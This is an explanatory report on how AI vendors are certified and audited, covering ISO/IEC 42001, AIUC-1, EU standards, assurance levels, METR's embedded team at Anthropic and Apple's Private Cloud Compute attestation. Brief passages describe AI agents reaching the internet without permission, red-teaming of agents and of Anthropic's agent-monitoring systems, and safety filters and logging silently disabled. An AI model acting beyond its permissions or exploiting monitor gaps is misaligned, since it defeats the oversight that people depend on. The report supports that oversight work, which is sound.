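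ISO defines a control as any measure that maintains or modifies risk, and notes that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". It defines effectiveness by how far a company carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. The company therefore sets much of the standard it has to meet, as with SOC 2 and the safety frameworks under SB 53. If the ranking company decides that its tool may reject women 10% more often than equally qualified men, an auditor can ask how it reached that figure and whether it considered discrimination law, but ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum gap for the auditor to apply.

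### How a company gets and keeps a certificate

ISO writes standards but doesn't certify anyone. A company hires a certification body, which follows the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1. The first audit has two stages. In stage one, the auditors read the company's documents and judge whether it is ready for stage two. In stage two, they interview staff and inspect records to see whether the system runs as the documents describe. They record each unmet requirement as a nonconformity. The company must correct major nonconformities before it gets the certificate, but it needs only a credible plan to correct minor ones.

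The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance visit, which covers only part of the management system, and examine the whole system again before they renew the certificate. They can suspend or withdraw it before it expires.

ISO/IEC 42001 audits test whether procedures operate, so a certificate is evidence that an auditor checked them. The audited company receives the audit report, but its customers usually see only the certificate, which doesn't list nonconformities. A company that barely passed therefore gets the same certificate as one that had no problems. A SOC 2 Type II report is more informative because its readers can see each test and each exception.

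Accreditation is formal recognition that a certifier is competent to certify. National bodies such as UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States grant it after examining the certifier's procedures and watching its auditors at work. An unaccredited firm can still sell certificates, which may look much the same to a customer. A certifier may be accredited only for other standards, so the customer has to check that its accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001.

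In July 2025 ISO added rules for these certifiers in ISO/IEC 42006, which supplements the general rules (ISO, 2025). According to *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, certifiers needed specific competence criteria for their staff because the market was new. For example, an auditor used to inspecting factories may not know what to ask about training data.

The final draft, which ISO (2025) circulated that January, contains these requirements in detail:

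- The certifier has to define the knowledge its people need, including knowledge of AI methods and of the client's use of them, such as fraud detection or healthcare. A team can pool its expertise.
- It may not advise a client on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out the client's internal audits, even if it calls them something else.
- It needs insurance or an equivalent in proportion to its clients' turnover. The draft specifies that this is not product liability cover.

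The contents list from ISO (2025) shows that the published standard has sections on the same subjects. A certifier may check whether a client is ready but may not recommend solutions. This ban on advice removes one of the conflicts of interest in SOC 2, but the larger one remains because the client still chooses and pays the certifier.

In the draft, the certifier sets the length of an audit by starting from the number of people who work on the client's AI and then adjusting for other factors. The adjustments matter a great deal because headcount is a poor guide to risk in AI, where a dozen engineers can run a model that millions of people use.

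### Reading a scope line

Like a SOC 2 report, a certificate applies only within its scope. ServiceNow, an American company whose software automates office work, says its certification is limited to the "Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) supporting ServiceNow AI". The scope includes agents and tools that use "internally developed and third-party AI models".

The certificate covers the management system, which the word "supporting" distinguishes from the products. Because the certified entity is ServiceNow, the auditors had no reason to visit the companies that trained the third-party models. They could examine how ServiceNow chooses those models and what it does when a supplier changes one. A customer can't use ServiceNow's certificate to find out how another company's model was trained.

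The general rules also require a certificate to identify the certified company's location, or its headquarters and the other sites covered. A buyer can compare that list with where the vendor's engineers work. ISO allows a company to certify only part of itself, in which case "top management" means the people who run that part.

A registry entry helps confirm that a certificate exists, but it may contain little about scope. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives the legal entity, the standard and a listing date of 21 October 2025. Anthropic refers readers to its Trust Center for the certificate.

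### Certifying a product instead

Computer security also has schemes that certify products. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, a vendor submits a named version of a product, such as a firewall, and a document stating the security requirements it should meet. A licensed laboratory tests that version against the requirements, and a national authority reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

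FIPS 140 is an American government standard for the modules that encrypt data. Laboratories feed a module inputs whose correct outputs they already know, inspect its design, and test how it handles keys. The certificate lists the module's version and the systems the laboratory tested it on. If the vendor changes the module's code, the certificate doesn't automatically cover the new version.

Product certificates can mislead as well. In 2002 Windows 2000 received a Common Criteria certificate at a fairly high level, but the requirements were written for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community", which does not describe the internet. In 2014 the Heartbleed flaw let attackers read passwords and keys from servers that used OpenSSL, a popular encryption library. The flaw was outside OpenSSL's FIPS-validated module, so a vendor could truthfully advertise validated encryption on a server that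 was leaking its customers' passwords.

Still, in both cases a reader could find out which version the laboratory had tested and against what. That is harder with AI, for two reasons.

AI products change too fast for certification to keep up. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and had moved on to GPT-6 Astra by September. Security evaluations often take many months, so by the time a model was certified, few customers might still be using it. Vendors also change the instructions, filters and tools around a model without giving it a new name. With ordinary software, an evaluator can often see which lines of code changed and retest only the parts they affect. But further training can alter a neural network's behaviour in areas the developer didn't mean to change, so even a small update may require repeating every test.

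The other difficulty is deciding what counts as correct. An encryption module's output is either right or wrong, but medical advice has no comparable set of correct answers to check against. A model may also answer a question well today and badly tomorrow when the wording changes. An evaluator has to estimate a failure rate from a sample of questions, and someone has to decide what rate is acceptable.

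A management certificate avoids both problems because it leaves the testing to the vendor, whose procedure for testing an update can stay the same while the model changes.

### AIUC-1: testing agents every quarter

A newer standard, AIUC-1, is meant to combine the two approaches. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that arranges insurance for AI agents, introduced it in 2025. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An auditor reviews the vendor's controls once a year, and testers attack the agent at least every three months, for example by trying to make it leak data or misuse its tools.

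Quarterly tests show what the agent does when somebody attacks it, which ISO/IEC 42001 leaves open. They also suit AI better than a single evaluation, but a vendor that updates its agent every two weeks would release about six versions between tests, and the testers would see only one of them. The vendor could reduce this gap by running the same tests itself before each update, but customers would then have to take its word for most of the results.

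Insurance gives the scheme an advantage over most certificates, because an insurer that pays when an agent causes harm loses money by approving a dangerous one. That incentive is stronger the more of the loss the certifier bears, but AIUC also benefits if more vendors pass. A few years of insurance claims would show whether certified agents cause fewer losses than others.

### Where the European standards stand

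Certification may soon matter more in the European Union. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, so they would apply to the applicant-ranking tool. If a company follows a harmonised standard, which is one the European Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

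The standards are late. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025, and it later extended the deadline to August 2026, according to a timeline from the Council of the EU. Partly because of the delay, the EU postponed the rules themselves through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The rules for uses such as hiring now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, from 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

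So far the only harmonised standard is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert. It mainly changes how a company can show compliance with Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it "changes everything". The standard gives no presumption that the ranking tool is accurate or unbiased.

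Standards that apply more directly to AI products are still unfinished. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government, listed drafts on risk management, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias and datasets as under development in July. ISO's series on testing AI was also incomplete. Both ISO and the European standards bodies finished a management standard first, perhaps because experts agree that a company should test for bias long before they agree on how much bias is acceptable.

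ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the EU AI Act, so a vendor that presents its certificate as proof of compliance is claiming too much. Makers of general-purpose models cannot yet rely on the presumption of conformity that harmonised standards provide, because as of October the Commission had not requested any standards for them. The Commission points them to a voluntary code of practice, which does not carry that presumption.

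Private bodies write these standards, which can still acquire legal force. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it reviews each finished standard before citing it. In November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, nevertheless asked the Commission to make the process more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Outsiders also normally have to buy ISO's standards to read them. ISO/IEC 42006, which is 31 pages long, costs 159 Swiss francs.

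### Do management standards change what companies do?

The best argument for a management standard is that many failures begin with a missing process, which a product test won't reveal. Before the Hugging Face attack, for example, one OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet without permission, but the company's leaders did not grasp the wider problem. Testing one of the models would not have shown this, but an auditor who asked how staff report such a discovery and who must act on it might have found the gap in time.

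A company can write a reporting procedure, show it to the auditor and then not follow it. Auditors look at samples, usually on dates the company knows in advance, so staff can tidy up the records beforehand. ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for anyone to know how often this happens, but researchers have studied the older standards it is modelled on.

Some of the results are encouraging. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash examined more than 3,700 American facilities in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005) and found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with government environmental rules. In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel compared Californian companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of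 injuries did not, so the quality standard did little for safety.

Allen Blackman's *Does Eco-Certification Boost Regulatory Compliance in Developing Countries?* (2012) is less encouraging. Using data on more than 80,000 Mexican facilities, he found that those recently fined for breaking environmental rules were more likely to seek ISO 14001 certification, so the certificate, like TRUSTe's privacy seals, attracted some of the worse performers. After certification, regulators fined them at about the same rate as similar uncertified plants.

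These studies could use fines, injuries and business records that existed independently of the certificates. Similar studies would be hard to do for AI because much of what the public knows about incidents comes from the companies. A certified company with good monitoring might even report more incidents than a careless one.

The difference between the American and Mexican results may come from how strictly each government enforced its rules, or from which companies sought certificates. Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor suggest that customers matter too. For *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (2006), they surveyed 172 Chinese firms that held ISO 9000 quality certificates. All had passed an audit, but some used the standard in their daily work much more than others. Firms used it more when their customers monitored them and were likely to penalise them for ignoring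 it. An AI vendor whose customers ask only for a copy of the certificate has less reason to use the standard in its daily work.

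## Auditors inside AI companies: assurance levels and METR at Anthropic

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor usually visits on a date the company knows in advance and looks at a sample of records. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed that leading AI companies admit auditors who stay longer and see far more. These auditors would check a company's safety and security claims against its confidential records, and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. In October 2026 Anthropic began an arrangement of this kind, giving a team from the nonprofit METR nearly the same access as its own employees have.

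The proposal is meant for cases where publishing more would not help. A company has good reason to keep some details secret, and few customers could interpret a monitoring system's raw logs. An outside expert can study such evidence in private and publish a conclusion. Readers have to trust the expert, so they need to know how much the expert saw and who paid for the review.

### Why the audit covers the whole company

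An audit can be right about one product and still mislead people about the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. A developer may guard its main chatbot well while giving selected partners a preview with weaker protections. An engineer may loosen a filter after the auditors have tested it. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may help carry them out once it is part of an agent that uses many tools. A company may filter its public product well but keep the model's weights on a poorly guarded server.

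For this reason the auditors would examine a company's computing hardware and its management as well as its models. A company that can't explain what all its chips are doing may be running a model the auditors don't know about. Interviews with staff can show who wrote a safety document, what pressure they were under, and whether anyone follows it.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they can give, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

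| Level | Typical length | What auditors can see | What they still take on trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with its filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or longer | Some of the models' internal workings, samples of logs, records of computer use and past incidents, and staff in several departments | That the areas they sampled are typical, and that nobody is actively deceiving them |
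| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, and any system, process or decision they choose | That the monitoring tools work, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | That nobody has invented a way to cheat that the designers did not foresee |

The levels differ most in how much deception an audit can detect. An AAL-1 auditor can find obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents, but can't detect deliberate concealment. AAL-2 auditors can catch carelessness and selective reporting of good test results, but would probably miss sustained deception. An AAL-3 audit should expose most concealment, unless the company has corrupted the monitoring or several parties are colluding. AAL-4 is meant to work even when the audited party is rich and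 determined to cheat. Brundage and colleagues compare it to the checks in arms control treaties and suggest it might one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice, based on what outside evaluators could do in late 2025. Most evaluators had only an ordinary customer's access and tested a model once, usually for dangerous abilities, without examining how the company was run. METR had gone further in October 2025, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. They count that review among the first AAL-1 audits. Three of their co-authors work at METR, so the grade is partly a self-assessment, but it is a modest one. METR had to assume that Anthropic answered many of its questions in good faith, and it warned that its methods would not hold up against a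 developer trying to game the review.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on tools that don't exist yet in usable form. AAL-3 auditors would need a reliable account of all the company's computing, including cryptographic proof of which training runs took place. AAL-4 auditors would also need to detect tampering with the chips. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, but marked both dates as uncertain. They expected AAL-2 to be possible by mid-2026 and recommended it as the next goal for the most advanced companies.

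Cost is a smaller obstacle, at least for those companies. By the paper's very rough estimates, an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

### One claim at each level

Suppose a vendor tells customers that "misuse monitoring covers all our deployed models". An AAL-1 auditor could send forbidden requests to the main product and ask to see the resulting alerts. If every request produced an alert, she could conclude that the monitoring worked on that product during the test period. But her only evidence that monitoring covers all the models would be the vendor's list of models and a manager's assurance that each is monitored.

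At AAL-2 she could compare the list with records of what the vendor's computers were running, and ask engineers who turns on the monitoring when they launch a model. She could also check that the model she had tested was the one customers were using. If the vendor had forgotten a model, she would have a fair chance of finding it, but she would still be working from a sample. If the vendor ran 40 versions of its models, one of them unmonitored, and she examined ten at random, she would miss it 75% of the time.

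An AAL-3 auditor could look at all 40, and her tools would alert her when a 41st appeared. She could then report that monitoring covered every deployment and continued to do so, provided the vendor had not tampered with the information she received. AAL-4 auditors would rely on signed reports from the hardware about which software each machine is running, rather than trust that information. They would also account for all the company's chips, so a hidden server with an unmonitored model would show up as unexplained computing power.

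Even at AAL-4, proof of coverage would not show how much the monitoring catches.

A case at Anthropic shows that safeguards can fail outside a company's public products. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant only for internal use stopped the filters from blocking dangerous biological content in contractors' chats. The setting also turned off logging, so nobody could find the flagged messages later without going back to the raw transcripts. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors.

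Anthropic then had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything people had typed during the affected period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from red-teaming, and 62 came from neither. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

An AAL-1 audit of the public chatbot would have missed this gap. An AAL-2 audit would have found it only if the auditors had happened to look at the contractors' systems. The vendor in the example might also argue that a model used only by contractors isn't "deployed", so an auditor should settle what the word means before testing.

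### When findings expire and who may audit

AI products change often, so Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to list the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. For example, a finding about misuse monitoring might list the models, interfaces and filter settings that the auditor checked. If the vendor then opened a new interface, the claim about "all" models would no longer be verified, although the evidence about the old interfaces might still be good.

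Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the frequency of checks to what is being checked: occasional thorough reviews of management and culture, an extra review after a major release or serious incident, and automatic monitoring of settings that can change overnight. An annual audit would be too slow, and a continuous deep audit would be too expensive.

The proposed rules for keeping auditors independent get stricter at each level. At AAL-1, auditors must disclose conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, they must wait before moving between an audit firm and a company it audits, must not depend too heavily on one client, and must disclose the terms on which they work. From AAL-3 upwards, the audited company may not pay for the audit, and an oversight body reads the unredacted report and can inspect the auditors' work. AAL-4 requires several teams that share no dependencies.

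### METR's access to Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it was commercially sensitive or could help malicious people.

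Six METR employees have company equipment and workspace at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), Сизов writes that the team can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues.

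METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged communications and details of how its models are built. METR may tell the public that Anthropic required a removal and whether METR thinks it was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the information.

Anthropic says an evaluator should not hold shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part fairly well. METR says it is funded mainly by donations, has taken no money from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It does get significant free access to the companies' models, which it would otherwise have to pay for. Operationally, a team that works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's laptops depends on the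 company a good deal.

Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and with the consulting firm Accenture, which has a more conventional relationship with its client. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will red-team models and test their safeguards. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company says it expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture and that it acknowledged in the partnership announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

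### What METR has published since

On 5 November METR published two assessments of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may have less time to notice and fix problems.

The work began on 12 August, two months before Anthropic announced the new arrangement, and ended on 29 October. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR received test scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training, and time with researchers who could explain them. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected.

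Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were far from certain, and would not have been surprised if it was 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR also estimated, again subjectively, that roughly 80% of the speed-up in October was due to AI.

METR's access was most clearly useful when it compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, which no outsider could have done. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a best estimate just below two and thought that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's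 indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate but didn't show how close it was to two, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The other assessment, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers the same report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Those models were nearly four months out of date by the time the public could read this, which shows that even a thorough audit can arrive too late to affect the decisions it concerns.

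Readers also can't check much of METR's reasoning. METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated purpose was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

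METR also states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, while the terms announced in October limit redaction to narrow categories. The assessment started in August, so it most likely followed earlier terms. The embedded team's next publications should show whether the narrower terms make a difference.

Neither November assessment tested a safeguard. METR came closer earlier in 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and, according to METR, found several new vulnerabilities. That is useful evidence about design, but METR's work so far offers little to a customer who wants to know whether misuse monitoring covers every public model.

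### Where the arrangement fits on the scale

Judging from the published terms, METR's position at Anthropic is closest to AAL-2. The team can interview staff and read internal documents over a period of months, which AAL-2 requires and AAL-1 does not. The arrangement also meets one AAL-3 rule, because METR's donors pay for its work.

It falls well short of AAL-3 in other ways. AAL-3 auditors have the authority to examine anything, and an oversight body reads what they write before anyone redacts it. METR has wide access, but Anthropic grants it, and nobody has described such a body. The November assessment was also narrower than a full AAL-2 audit. It lasted 11 weeks, covered one kind of risk, and relied on records and interviews without testing the unreleased models. If Anthropic had withheld a set of results to mislead METR, METR might not have noticed.

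### Auditors who can be sent home

SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, mainly because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. SE Gyges also considers METR too small and too close to the people it assesses. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

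Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. The comparison describes METR's access well but its power poorly, because Anthropic could end that access at any time, whereas a bank can't tell a government examiner to leave.

METR's answer is mostly that it has kept its funding separate from the companies, decides its own methods and conclusions, and can reveal that a company has redacted something. Its published record also suggests that it is willing to criticise its host. In May 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence,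 but it agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

The criticism is substantive, but METR still agreed with Anthropic in both May and November that the risk was low. Nobody has yet seen what would happen if the team concluded that a valuable model was too dangerous to release. Anthropic could not veto the publication, but it could decline to invite METR back. That would hurt its reputation somewhat, especially after it promised the access in public.

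Brundage and colleagues accept that evaluators depend on companies' willingness to cooperate. They would reduce that dependence by making audits a condition of something companies want, such as government contracts. A company that removed its auditors would then lose those contracts as well as goodwill.

### Auditing without settled standards

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, thinks enthusiasm for audits has grown faster than the science behind them. She says companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. An auditor who certifies compliance with a weak standard may do harm by making that standard look strong. TRUSTe's privacy seals did something similar, and so did Delve's reports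 if the accusations against it are true. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found similar doubts about the science as evaluators took on more work for Anthropic and OpenAI.

Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch in a comment on the METR arrangement that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access. EconoTimes repeats her comment.

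Brundage and colleagues propose letting auditors choose their own tests instead of only confirming the company's. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the American board that inspects accounting firms. These proposals would help against a lazy or compliant auditor, but not when nobody knows how to make the measurement an audit needs.

The objection is strongest for broad claims, such as that a model would never resist its developers. It is weaker against the claim about misuse monitoring, because an auditor can compare a list of models with a set of logs without a theory of how AI might go wrong. In its May review, METR also found a miscounted survey answer without needing an agreed standard for catastrophic risk.

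Cotra proposes that companies publish the evidence so that other researchers can argue over it and standards can develop. The November redactions show how hard that will be. METR had the evidence and wanted to explain its reasoning, but the most informative parts were the ones Anthropic most wanted to keep from competitors.

### The security risk of letting auditors in

A spy could bribe or hack anyone who can read a company's secrets. If each leading developer admits several audit teams, and the same teams visit several developers, a single breach could expose more than one company.

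Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and hired hackers, under strict terms. An AI company could show its most sensitive documents to only some of the auditors, and only on its own premises. It could also have an AI system analyse material too sensitive for any outsider to read, though an auditor would then have to trust the system's summary.

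METR describes its own procedures in *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026). It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and marks its documents and discussion channels accordingly. Only researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its answers. New staff go through background checks and practise deflecting awkward questions in mock interviews.

These measures are sensible, but METR's description of them is also a claim about controls. A developer deciding whether to trust METR with its secrets would want to know whether the controls had operated, just as a customer would with a vendor's controls. The developer can apply some of its own controls to the visitors by issuing them company laptops, as Anthropic has done.

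None of these measures would have made the November assessment easier to check. Anthropic trusted METR's team with the evidence but objected to publishing it. For such cases, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board, and sometimes to a regulator, and a redacted version to the public. A hospital or bank that buys the company's models would normally get the redacted version.

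## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: checking which software is running

A hospital that reads METR's redacted assessment has to trust METR. In 2024 Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, and tried to reduce how much its users must take on trust. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple says it deletes a user's data after returning the answer and that nobody at the company can see the data, not even staff with administrative access to the servers.

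These are precise claims about controls, but customers of an ordinary cloud service could not check either one. An engineer could add a line of code that records every request, and nobody outside the company would know. Apple designed PCC so that a user's device checks which software a server is running before sending it anything, and that researchers can examine that software.

### From public log to encrypted request

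The check relies on cryptographic hashes, which are short, fixed-length strings that a public formula computes from files. The same file always produces the same hash, even the smallest change produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. A phone can therefore identify a huge program by comparing a few dozen characters. Engineers call a program's hash its measurement.

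The process has three steps:

1. Apple publishes the measurements of all PCC code in a public log. Anyone can read the log, and Apple cannot remove or alter an entry without detection.
2. When a server starts, its hardware measures the software and runs only code that Apple has approved. The server then produces a report of those measurements, signed with a key that its security chip will not release. This is remote attestation: a signed hardware report that lets a distant party check which software a machine is running.
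3. The user's device checks the signature and looks for the measurements in the log. If they match a published release, the device encrypts the request so that only servers it has checked can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

Researchers can download the same software, compute its hash and confirm that it matches the one in the log. They can then look for code that would break Apple's promises. Apple says, for example, that staff have no remote login to the servers, that only approved types of log entry can leave the servers, and that each restart makes anything left on the disk unreadable.

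Apple promises to publish each software image within 90 days of logging its measurements, so a phone may send data to software that no outsider has yet seen. If the release were bad, researchers could prove it later, because Apple could not substitute a clean image with the same hash, but users would already have sent their data.

### What a match proves

A match proves that a server is running specific code, provided the hardware reports accurately, but Apple's promise about users' data depends on more than that.

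| What has to be true | Evidence for it | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The server runs the software in the log | Remote attestation | Someone misuses a signing key |
| That software deletes data and keeps staff out | Researchers' inspection | Everyone overlooks a flaw |
| The hardware is sound | Apple's checks on its suppliers and servers | Someone tampers with a chip |

Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a review by an outside security firm, praised much of the design but warned that attestation gives users only limited guarantees, because Apple effectively owns the keys. Apple designs the chip, certifies each server and writes the phone software that checks the attestation. If Apple is honest, a thief would struggle to exploit a stolen user request, but Apple could in principle certify a server that misreported its software.

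An outside observer monitors part of the process by which Apple inspects and certifies servers. Apple also commissions quarterly SOC 3 reports, each covering the previous 12 months, on how it sets up the servers and keeps verifying them. An audit suits this part of the claim because no phone can check what happened in a data centre before a server was switched on. But SOC 3 reports don't show readers the auditor's tests, and this auditor gives no opinion on Apple's AI services.

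Apple also assumes that a skilled attacker might break into a few servers. A relay run by another company hides each user's internet address, and only a small group of servers can read each request. An attacker who controlled one server would see a small share of requests and could not easily choose whose requests those were.

### An empty safeguard in published code

In July 2026 an outside researcher showed that matching software can still be unsafe. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw in the first program that runs when a PCC server starts. The program unpacked downloaded files without checking where they would be written, so an attacker who controlled the server's configuration could write files with full privileges. The researcher used this flaw to redirect the server's operating data, including data about its AI processing, to his own machine. *Apple Pays Sentry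 Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, 2026) identifies him as Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security firm Sentry.

Two controls could have stopped him. Apple had a function for validating this part of the configuration, but it was empty in the published source code. The program could also compare each download with an expected hash, but the hash was optional, so an attacker who supplied the configuration could leave it out.

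A server running the flawed program would have passed the phone's check, because Apple had published that exact program. But publication also helped Selmanaj find the flaw. He worked in Apple's Virtual Research Environment, which runs genuine PCC software on a researcher's own Mac. Apple released it with a detailed security guide and offers rewards of $50,000 to $1 million, according to SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection*. If an ordinary cloud service had the same flaw, the vendor might have sincerely told customers that it validated its configurations, and they could not have discovered that the validation function did nothing.

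### PCC on Google's servers

In June 2026 Apple began extending PCC to Google's data centres, where it runs on chips from NVIDIA, Intel and Google. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that for components an attacker could use to steal users' data, attestation depends on keys from at least two independent vendors. This partly answers Trail of Bits, because a false component could not pass attestation with one vendor's keys alone. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident record of the Google hardware in the system. Apple still controls the software, and its devices accept only software it has approved.

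Apple said its core requirements "remain exactly the same" on Google's servers, but also that the servers would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during a summer preview. Some of the protections were therefore promised but not yet in place during the preview. Apple promised to publish the software for inspection, as it does for its own servers, and to release an updated security guide and details of the research programme later in the year.

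### Signing the result of a safety test

PCC's guarantees concern privacy, so a match does not show whether Apple's model gives dangerous advice. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to safety tests in which the developer does not want to give the auditor its model, and the auditor does not want to share the test questions, because the developer could train the model on them.

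Their solution is to run the test inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a computer that isolates a program and encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or change it. The developer may first use a TEE to make a smaller version of the model, with a signed record of which original it came from. The audit then works as follows:

1. The TEE proves by remote attestation that it is running the agreed public software. The developer sends it the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test.
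2. The TEE runs the test and produces a single overall result. It signs a statement linking that result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data, and publishes the statement in a log.
3. When a customer later uses the model, another TEE checks that the model's hash matches the audited one. It returns each answer with a signed statement linking the answer to the model and its test result.

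The last step addresses the risk, present in most audits, that the vendor serves a different model from the one the auditor tested. Auditors at the two highest AI Assurance Levels would need tools of this kind.

The prototype ran a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on Amazon's servers. Processing 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) cost $5.80 in the TEE, $2.61 on the same kind of processor without one, and $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models. The TEE therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, and it was about 110 times slower. Schnabl and colleagues put the TEE's cost at 21.7 times the GPU's, but that is the ratio for the processor without a TEE.

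Most of that cost came from using an ordinary processor, and the protection only roughly doubled the price. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with built-in TEEs to reduce the total overhead to about five times. An audit might use a few thousand questions, so even the prototype's price would be tolerable for the audit, but not for serving millions of customers afterwards.

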